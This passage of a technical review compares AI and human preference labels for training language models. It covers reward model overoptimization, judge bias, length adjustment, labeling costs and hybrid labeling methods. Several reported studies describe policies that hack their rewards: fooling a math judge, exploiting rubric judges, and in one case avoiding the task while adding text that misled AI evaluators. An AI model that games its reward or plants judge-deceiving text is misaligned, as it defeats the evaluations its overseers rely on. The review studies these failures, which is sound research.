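|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 53% | 43% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 27% | 60% | 12% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 10% | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 20% | 80% | 1.80 | −0.60 |

Early in training, the policy moves from plain summaries to good ones, and both reward and quality rise. Later, it starts to write dramatic summaries instead. By the last row of the table, the policy has the highest reward but is worse than when it started.

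### Distance, reward model size and data

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. The model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimized policies against these smaller models.

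They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For PPO, the gain in true quality followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ reflects how fast quality rises early on and $b$ how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. Quality peaks where $\log d=a/b-1$. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the peak is a gain of about 1.36 at a distance of 2.7, and the whole gain is gone by a distance of 7.4. Lowering $b$ to 0.4 moves the peak out to 4.5 and raises it to about 1.79.

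Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and nearly the same $a$, so quality peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times gave no improvement. A larger policy gained less from training because it started better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

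Gao and colleagues found that penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point had about the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve quality at any given distance from that starting point. They warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Random error alone doesn't explain a fall in quality. If the reward equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, expected quality rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the reward:

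$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

When true quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of the measured gain is real, and quality never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in quality mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data, where its errors are less regular.

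The same problem occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length during training did not stop the decline in quality.

A newer study asks how far a given number of labels can take a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in quality is at most

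$$\sigma_q\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence from the starting policy, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma_q$ is the spread in quality among responses, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't raise the limit and may do harm. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons raises the largest useful $K$ by only $\log 100$, or about 4.6.

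Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70B reward model as the standard of quality, and the results fit this slow growth well. The fit was only slightly worse when random noise had changed about a third of the labels. The researchers selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, so they have yet to test the law on policies that change during training.

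In both synthetic studies, the same model defines quality and supplies the labels. The experiments therefore show how a reward model can fail to match its labeler, but not how a labeler's preferences can fail to match what users need. Human and AI labels can differ both in how well a reward model learns them and in how well they reflect users' needs.

### Signs in the feedback comparisons

Bai and colleagues saw overoptimization in their Constitutional AI policies. Over-trained versions became too harsh when responding to harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance to most of their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Both habits look like exaggerations of behavior rewarded under the principles, namely objecting to harm and being kind.

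The researchers found several partial remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and accusation. They also used 16 principles instead of one, which made the reward model's scores more robust. The 40% to 60% limit on the step-by-step labeler's probabilities also helped, and worked better than a looser limit of 20% to 80%.

The tighter limit cuts the reward gap for a label of 0.99 from 4.6 to 0.4, so with the same penalty the policy gains less by moving far from its starting point. The limits may therefore have delayed the problem more than they solved it, and a stronger penalty might have had the same effect. Bai and colleagues judged these remedies by reading responses and reported no figures for them.

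Their human-feedback policy exaggerated the evasiveness that its labelers had rewarded, so both kinds of feedback went wrong in the same study, but in different ways.

In the Google study, by contrast, policies trained on human labels and policies trained on AI labels both began adding stray symbols to the end of their summaries, so the source of the labels is unlikely to be the cause. The study can't show which reward would have failed first, because Lee and colleagues had people rate only one well-chosen saved version of each policy.

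### Long training against a judge

Judge rewards are now used in practice. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which scores responses against rubrics.

Mathematics is the cleanest test because solutions can be checked against an answer key instead of by another judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was based on the probability it gave that the final answer was right. The table shows results for the larger policy (1.5 billion parameters) before training and after 150 steps.

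| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | n/a | 61% → 65% |

In one case, the 7B judge accepted a fluent solution that was correct until its last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than four points during training. In a bigger test, training on the answer key raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, which shows that this policy could improve. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with the answer key.

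Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end of training, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 pairings. The judge's ability seemed to matter more than its advantage over the policy, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two. Wang used no drift penalty, and larger policies may behave differently.

Rubrics make the judge's task more specific, but they don't eliminate reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the results.

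Every 25 steps, the researchers took the rubric items that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The errors were mostly ordinary, such as crediting an answer that met only part of a requirement.

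The medical policies showed the same pattern on HealthBench. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps, and the policy had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the last measurement, at 31.6%. The strong judge may have prevented the decline or only delayed it.

Even training against the strong judge didn't guarantee a better policy overall. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), frontier models that compared responses without a rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy covered more of the required points, but its answers were less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics had mostly rewarded including content, so grading accurately against them could not correct for what they left out.

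*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports a peak and then a decline. A stronger judge from another model family scored the policy every 20 steps. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak while the training judge's score kept improving. If the training judge had only been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen together.

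### When the evaluator fails too

Liu and colleagues ran some of the longest tests, training policies against their small distilled judges for up to 1,200 steps. They evaluated the policies with gpt-oss-120b, the model those judges had learned from. With judges that scored immediately, most policies eventually earned the maximum training reward of 9, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and raised the peak score. A drift penalty did not prevent the collapse at any of the four strengths tested.

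An untrained Qwen3-4B judge that reasoned before scoring did little better. The scores it gave the policies rose quickly, but the policies improved only slightly when judged by gpt-oss-120b.

The judges that had learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning only seemed to solve the problem. The evaluator's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then shot up. The researchers read 100 responses from one of these policies, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it consistently avoided the task and added text that misled AI judges. It also misled GPT-4.1, which gave it 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5's 85.2%.

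The late jump in scores was therefore a more complete failure than the earlier collapses, even though it looked like success. If no one had read the responses, the experiment would have seemed like strong evidence for reasoning judges.

### Do AI-labeled rewards fail sooner?

The available evidence doesn't show that the two rewards behave differently when training continues for long. In *AlpacaFarm*, the reward from human labels failed first, but people evaluated the policy trained on that reward, while GPT-4 evaluated the policy trained on its own labels. None of the long studies from 2026 included a reward trained on human labels. A fair test would need people to judge both policies at the same distances from the starting model, well past the point where a developer would normally stop training.

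Either result is plausible. AI labels are usually more consistent and more plentiful, so a reward model can copy its labeler more closely, which should delay the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. But a closer copy also reproduces the labeler's biases, which a policy can exploit just as well. Scoring responses directly removes the copying step but leaves the judge's mistakes, which were enough to ruin some of Wang's policies.

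AI feedback makes it cheaper to keep retraining the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, raises final quality by $b\,d\log k$. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining on human feedback.

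A developer can also try to stop training before quality falls, but the training reward doesn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write responses given the rubric, then measured how much less likely it was to write them without it. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of when the frontier models' scores peaked. But the signal is based on the rubric, so it would not have revealed the fall in accuracy and relevance that the rubric missed.

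## Can the choice of evaluator decide the winner?

The choice of evaluator can decide the winner when two policies are close in quality. A policy trained on one model's preferences learns that model's biases along with its good judgment, so it has an advantage when the same model or a similar one evaluates its responses. Human evaluators have biases too. They often miss factual errors, especially in confidently written text, and like many AI evaluators, they tend to prefer longer responses.

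### The same two policies under two evaluators

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then compared the two fine-tuned models' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval questions.

| Evaluator | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
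| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each evaluator preferred its own student. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage, by analogy with the leakage of test questions into training data.

A simple model separates the students' quality from the evaluators' favoritism. Suppose the log-odds that GPT-4o's student wins are $q+m$ when GPT-4o evaluates and $q-m$ when Gemini does. Here $q$ is the difference in quality, and $m$ is the advantage a student gets when its teacher is the evaluator. Then

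$$q=\tfrac12\Big(\log\tfrac{0.551}{0.449}+\log\tfrac{0.368}{0.632}\Big)\approx-0.17,\qquad m\approx0.37$$

By this estimate, an impartial evaluator would prefer GPT-4o's student about 46% of the time. But the estimate assumes that both evaluators favor their own students equally. When three people judged answers to 100 of the questions, Gemini seemed more biased than GPT-4o, so the true figure may be higher.

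A similar table for human and AI labels would require people and the labeling model to each evaluate both policies. Most studies report only one row.

### Labels pass on less than answers

The students in the table imitated their teachers' answers. Li and colleagues also tested preference labels, which had a much smaller effect. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on answers written by people, then used DPO to train one copy on GPT-4o's choices between responses and another on Gemini's. Both teachers apparently judged the same pairs, so the two copies could pick up differences in the teachers' preferences but not in their writing styles.

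The next table shows preference leakage scores, averaged over AlpacaEval and the harder Arena-Hard questions. When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the win rates the two evaluators give the same student. In the table above, that gap is 18 points.

| How the evaluator is related to the student's training | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| It wrote the answers | 23.6% |
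| A model that had imitated it wrote the answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote the answers | 8.9% |
| A model from a newer series in the same family wrote the answers | 2.8% |
| It supplied only preference labels | 5.2% |

The score for labels was 7.7% on Arena-Hard but only 2.7% on AlpacaEval, which could be chance. If both evaluators are equally biased, the average score of 5.2% means a policy gains two or three points when its own labeler evaluates it. That could make a tie look like a narrow win, but it couldn't hide a ten-point difference. Sharma and colleagues used one model as both critic and evaluator, which may therefore have helped RLAIF a little. The risk is greater with datasets such as UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 both supplied the labels and wrote some of the responses.

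The evaluators didn't seem to recognize the answers they favored. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify their own students' answers, they did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart (the third had learned from Llama 3.3) was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers contained traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Warning the evaluator against favoritism didn't help, but correcting its verdicts with human-labeled examples reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

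An evaluator from another company isn't necessarily independent. The leakage score measures only how much two evaluators disagree, so the near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could mean that neither was biased or that both had the same biases.

### Newer measurements

A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. To account for this, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had different judges score the same answers. They used models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. The Yi judge, for example, gave Yi's answers an average score of 49.7%, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%.

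All four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for human judgments of quality. Familiarity may explain part of it, since text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, token by token, as other text. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The researchers tested existing models, so the results don't show how much of this preference a policy would learn from a judge's labels.

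The bias is common but not universal:

- *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark in seven languages, reports that most judges favored related models more than people and unrelated judges did.
- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a small Gemma model overrated its own medical answers by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own family.
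- *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong family preference among frontier models judging responses about child safety.

Even a biased judge can rank models correctly when the models differ enough in quality. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each rank the same five models, and all three produced the same order. Claude 3 Opus ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself, and Mistral Large ranked both above itself.

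Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because their errors overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.174 between judges' errors. If every pair of judges had this correlation, $n$ equally accurate judges would be worth

$$\frac{n}{1+0.174\,(n-1)}$$

independent ones. Five judges would be worth about three, and no panel would be worth more than six.

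A second judge is still a useful check. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) scored its policies with GPT-5-mini and then again with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the same training method had the best average both times. But policies can fool an unrelated judge too, as some of those trained by Liu and colleagues did on an outside benchmark.

### Two ways to adjust for length

Preference training usually makes responses longer, and evaluators often reward length. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible raised its AlpacaEval win rate against its own standard answers from 50.0% to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise cut the win rate to 22.9%. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in one of the four judges it studied.

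Lee and colleagues adjusted for length with a logistic regression fitted to each comparison between two policies. If a response from policy A has length $\ell_A$ and the one from policy B has length $\ell_B$, the predicted probability that raters prefer A is

$$\sigma\Big(a+b\,\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\Big)$$

The length-adjusted win rate is $\sigma(a+b)$, the prediction for two responses of equal length.

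The main weakness is the length ratio, which is further from 1 when A's response is twice as long as the other policy's than when it is half as long. The result can therefore depend on which policy the researchers call A, and the two policies' adjusted win rates may not add up to 100%. The regression also doesn't account for the prompt. If a policy tends to write longer summaries of difficult posts and also loses more often on those posts, the regression will attribute losses to length that were caused by difficulty.

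AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate addresses both problems. Dubois and colleagues model the probability that a model beats a fixed baseline on instruction $x$ as

$$\sigma\Big(\theta+\phi\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)+\psi\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term, $\theta$, is the difference in quality. The second is the effect of length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the model's and baseline's responses and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between those lengths. The third accounts for how difficult the instruction is for the baseline. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions.

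Swapping the model and the baseline reverses the sign of each term, so their win rates always add up to 100%. Because $\tanh$ levels off, each further increase in length has less effect. In an invented example with $\theta=0.2$, $\phi=0.5$ and no instruction effect, the predicted win rate is 64% for a response one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 55% for one of equal length.

With this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the prompts for concise and detailed answers. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

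The AlpacaEval method also needs much more data. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each instruction from the results of more than 120 models, but a study of two or three policies has few results to use. Developers can also exploit the adjustment. The researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left only its best ones whole. These answers had a raw win rate of just 3.7%, but the length adjustment raised it to 25.9%. A safeguard in the regression reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

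Both methods can also remove real improvements. A longer summary may be better because it includes an important fact that a shorter one leaves out, and the adjustment can't separate that benefit from a preference for length itself. The raw win rate is a better guide to which response people would choose, but the adjusted rate shows more clearly whether a policy has learned more than to write at length.

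### What human raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well crowdworkers notice errors. They had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with instructions to sound cautious or confident. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of responses marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

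| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in confident responses, where the researchers found the most. Their instructions told them to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, but apparently many didn't check thoroughly. The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked only about 60 responses in each style and knew what they were testing. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too wide to be chance.

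A separate group of crowdworkers, who scored responses for overall quality, also gave factual errors little weight. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a response's score much more than getting a fact wrong. Scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. Responses that sounded more assertive also scored higher (a correlation of 0.68), though Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertiveness caused the higher scores.

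Human evaluation can therefore favor human feedback for the same reason that an AI judge can favor its own labels. If labelers reward confident mistakes, the policy learns to make them, and similar raters then fail to notice them. In the Google study, the RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as a poster's age, which a rater could easily have missed without checking the post carefully.

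### Why human judgment still matters

Hosking and colleagues' evidence is a reason to distrust quick human judgments, but not human judgment in general. People who checked more carefully found the errors that the crowdworkers had missed. The researchers conclude that human evaluation is still necessary, and they recommend using trained raters or carefully combining several raters' judgments. Lee and colleagues similarly say that human experts trained to apply strict policies should be the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

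Preference training is also meant to produce responses that people would endorse on reflection. An AI judge that disagrees with a hurried rater may be right, but only because the rater would change their mind after checking the facts. Researchers also validate AI judges against human judgments, as Dubois and colleagues did with Chatbot Arena's votes.

Careful human judgment is still noisy. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two graduate-level language researchers gave the same verdict on only 66.5% of 400 pairs. Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in taste, which no evaluator should be expected to resolve. But whether a summary gives the right price for a computer doesn't depend on raters' preferences, and can be checked against the original post.

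### What a fair comparison would need

Even the Google study lacked part of what a fair comparison needs. It had separate human raters and a length adjustment, but no second evaluator for the finished policies, and its only check of accuracy covered 70 summaries. A better study would have:

- **Blind human raters.** They shouldn't know which policy wrote a response or have supplied any of the training labels. Their instructions should match the labelers', unlike in *Constitutional AI*, and they need enough time to check claims.
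- **An unrelated AI evaluator.** It should come from a different family than the labeler and the models that wrote the training responses. Researchers should show it each pair in both orders and compare a sample of its verdicts with those of careful human raters.
- **Length control.** The study should report win rates with and without adjustment. If the winner changes, a further comparison between policies trained to write responses of similar length could show why.
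- **Tests of facts and safety.** These should include questions with known answers, along with both harmful requests and harmless ones that a policy might needlessly refuse. Win rates alone can hide serious damage. When Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained policies for harmlessness with a weak judge, win rates under that judge often passed 90% even as accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%.

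## What should a fixed labeling budget buy?

On current evidence, AI should supply most of the labels and people should label a small part of the data. Some of the human labels should go to random pairs, to measure how the AI's preferences differ from people's, and some to pairs that the AI probably got wrong. The best split is uncertain, because most of the experiments test reward models or use a language model in place of people.

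### What a label costs

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a preference label for a pair of Reddit summaries cost about $0.06 from an AI and $0.67 from a person. For the AI label they used GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 L did the actual labeling. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. The prompt averaged 830 tokens and the rationale 61, and the labeler judged each pair in both orders, so the price in dollars was

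$$2\times\Big(\frac{830\times0.03}{1000}+\frac{61\times0.06}{1000}\Big)\approx0.057$$

For the human label, they used Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, or $0.67 per label.

The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, the higher pay of experts, and the work of setting up AI labeling. It also seems to count the prompt only once for each order of the responses, though the AI labeler processes it again with the rationale attached. Counting both passes would raise the AI price to about $0.11, still a sixth of the human price.

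Newer prices vary widely with the task and the model. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports costs of $0.083 per human label and about $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label for classifying TikTok comments as hate speech. But *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the price of GPT-5.2 Pro at about $0.36 per example, assuming 10,000 tokens each. In that study, three crowdworkers together cost £0.41 per example, and a self-hosted model would cost at most $0.0025. A leading model that reads or reasons at length can therefore cost nearly as much as crowdworkers. Even the Google study's short prompt would cost about $0.06 at GPT-5.2 Pro's prices.

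Quality control also makes human labels more expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples. Discarding unreliable workers' answers raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the price of human preference labels at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Experts cost far more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 1,530 preference judgments and 1,539 rubric ratings from 51 lawyers and valued their time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgment or rating. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At that rate, an oncologist who needed six minutes per pair would cost $50 per label.

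### What $6,700 buys

At the 2023 prices, $6,700 buys 10,000 human labels or about 112,000 AI labels. At the lawyers' average price, it buys about 420 expert judgments.

If all labeling errors were random, the AI labels would be a much better purchase. With human labelers wrong 15% of the time, the noise formula from the earlier section implies that the AI could be wrong on almost 40% of pairs before its labels became the worse buy. But the extra AI labels can't reveal or correct a bias they all share.

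Checking for bias takes only a small part of the budget. Human labels for a thousand pairs cost $670, which leaves enough for about 100,000 AI labels. If the AI agrees with people on 78% of those thousand pairs, the margin of error on that rate is about 2.6 percentage points.

Even a small sample of human labels can reveal a large bias in AI judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of responses, each with one in markdown and one in plain prose, and preferred the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often on the same pairs. The margin of error on the human figure is about 13 points, so the larger gaps are real.

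### Simply mixing the labels

Lee and colleagues ran an early test of combining human and AI feedback on summaries. They trained a reward model on both kinds of labels and compared the resulting policy with one trained on human labels alone.

| Comparison | Win rate | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of label vs. SFT | 71% | 61% |
| Human labels vs. SFT | 74% | 67% |
| Both kinds vs. human labels | 48% | 46% |

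The difference between 71% and 74% is not statistically significant, and raters had no clear preference in the direct comparison. The AI labels brought no visible benefit, but a small gain or loss could have gone undetected.

One likely reason is that the human dataset already had about 92,000 pairs, so the reward model may have had little left to learn from more labels of similar quality. Relabeling a pair also adds less than labeling a new one, and it is unclear from the paper whether the AI labeled new summaries or pairs that people had already judged.

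Mixing human and AI labels can also add bias. In the earlier example, 70% of people but only 40% of AI labels favored a short summary. An equal mixture would favor it 55% of the time.

Lee and colleagues suggest two other designs they did not test. A developer could train first on AI labels, then collect human labels on the improved policy's responses. Or the developer could use far more AI labels than human ones, which is closer to how a limited budget would work in practice.

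### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* offers a better way to combine the two. People label a small sample of pairs that the AI has labeled too, and the difference between the two sets of labels is used to correct the training loss. The main method, debiased DPO (DDPO), minimizes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i\in\text{AI}}\ell_i(\hat z_i)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{human}}w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i)-\ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

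Here $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$, $\hat z_i$ is the AI's label and $z_i$ is the human label. The first sum is ordinary DPO on $N$ AI-labeled pairs. The second uses $n$ pairs with both labels to estimate how much the AI labels distort that loss. In the short-summary example, the sample would show that the AI favors the short summary about 30 percentage points less often than humans do, and the correction would raise the estimate from 40% to about 70%.

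When different models wrote the responses in the two datasets, the weight $w_i$ is larger for human-labeled pairs that resemble the AI-labeled ones. If the same model wrote both sets, every weight is 1.

The theory assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can represent the preferences behind them. The human sample must also cover the kinds of responses the AI labeled, since it can't reveal a bias on kinds it doesn't contain. A second method, DIPO, drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses, but it needs new responses and AI judgments throughout training.

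The correction works best when the AI and people rarely disagree. Suppose a developer only wants to know how often people prefer the shorter of two summaries, and the true answer is 70%. With $n$ human labels alone, the variance of the estimate is $0.21/n$. With the correction and unlimited AI labels, it is

$$\frac{\nu-b^2}{n}$$

where $\nu$ is the share of pairs on which the AI and human labels differ and $b$ is the AI's bias. If they differ on 5% of pairs and the bias is zero, the correction makes each human label worth about four. If they differ on 22%, as in the Google study's labeling test, it brings no gain over the human labels alone. Training a policy is more complicated than estimating one number, but the paper's error bound for DDPO depends on disagreement in a similar way.

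In most experiments, the researchers started with pairs that had reliable labels, from either people or a language model, and reversed 40% of them at random to imitate AI labels. They then restored the original labels on 20% of the pairs. In two other experiments, a stronger language model supplied the reliable labels and another model supplied the less reliable ones. The table shows win rates at a low sampling temperature, which are comparable only within a row.

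| Experiment | Labels simply mixed | With correction | Reliable labels on every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random errors, DDPO | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random errors, DDPO | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, model labels with 62% agreement, DDPO | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| Summaries, model labels with 78% agreement, DIPO | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

With random errors, the correction closed about 90% of the gap between mixed and fully reliable labels. With real model labels, it closed about 60% of the gap on dialogue and 20% on summaries. In the summary experiment, giving the reliable labels extra weight raised the win rate further, to 82.4%.

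The results with random errors are the least relevant to real AI labelers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* found that AI judges' preferences differ from people's in ways that depend on the data, including attention to superficial features such as a citation's year. The experiments also lack a policy trained only on the 20% of pairs with reliable labels, so they can't show that the AI labels were worth including.

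### Sending likely mistakes to people

The statistical method works with a representative human sample, while Xu and colleagues try to find the AI's mistakes and have people correct them. In their method, RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), GPT-4o first labels the pairs and a reward model trains on its labels. The reward model then scores both responses in each pair. If the response GPT-4o preferred scores much higher, the label is probably right. If the rejected response scores much higher, the method reverses the label automatically. People label the pairs where the rejected response scores higher by a smaller margin, starting with those closest to the cutoff for automatic reversal.

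The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO. People label about 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs.

The table compares this with AI labels alone, with the same number of human labels on random pairs, and with human labels throughout. It gives win rates against SFT, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

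| Labels | Dialogue, GPT-4o | Summaries, GPT-4o | Summaries, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| AI, plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

The targeted labels did much better than the random ones, and slightly better than having humans label every pair. At the 2023 prices, having AI label all 93,000 summary pairs and humans label 7% of them would cost about $9,900, compared with $62,300 for having humans label them all.

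The choice of pairs may explain only part of the advantage. The targeted method relabeled the whole dataset with a reward model, which can remove random errors, while the random method kept the remaining AI labels. Filtering and repetition also mattered. In a test on dialogue with GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of the full method raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%, while the same number of targeted labels without filtering or repetition raised it to only 75.8%.

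The "human" answers also came from the cleaned datasets described earlier, not from new annotators. Those datasets relied on a reward model trained on all the human labels, so each answer contained some information from the labels that the method was supposed to do without. Real annotators would make more errors, especially on hard pairs, so the 6% to 7% figure is probably too optimistic.

### Human guidance for AI labelers

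*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines the two kinds of labeling on a much larger scale. The researchers collected 40 million existing preference pairs and had people verify a small part of them. When an AI labeler judged a new pair, its prompt included similar pairs that people had labeled. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels, then looked for more pairs like the ones it got wrong. After eight rounds, reward models and AI labelers checked the remaining data without further human help.

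The researchers ran a single round of the process in several ways to test its parts separately. Filtering new pairs with AI labels alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3.

The amount of help annotators received made a large difference. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when annotators also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed. It reached 74.2 when they could also use search engines and leading language models, so the "human" labels that did best were partly a product of AI.

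The researchers also measured how often each method agreed with labels that people had verified.

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI and people | 87% | 77% |
| AI and people, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

The people who made the verified labels could use AI tools, which may favor the combined methods. People still seem to add most on subjective questions, where they led the AI by 13 points in the table, compared with 6 on objective ones. The researchers found AI labelers more efficient and reliable than their human annotators on mathematics and code.

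Over all eight rounds, the full method raised the reward model's score to 83.0, while a version without human guidance ended at about 74. That version automatically kept every pair whose existing label matched the reward model's preference, so early mistakes could survive. The AI judges were also better than that version's score implies, averaging 86.0 when the researchers combined them all and tested them directly on a similar set of benchmarks. The researchers did not train policies on the separate human, AI and mixed labels, so these gains may not carry over fully to a finished model.

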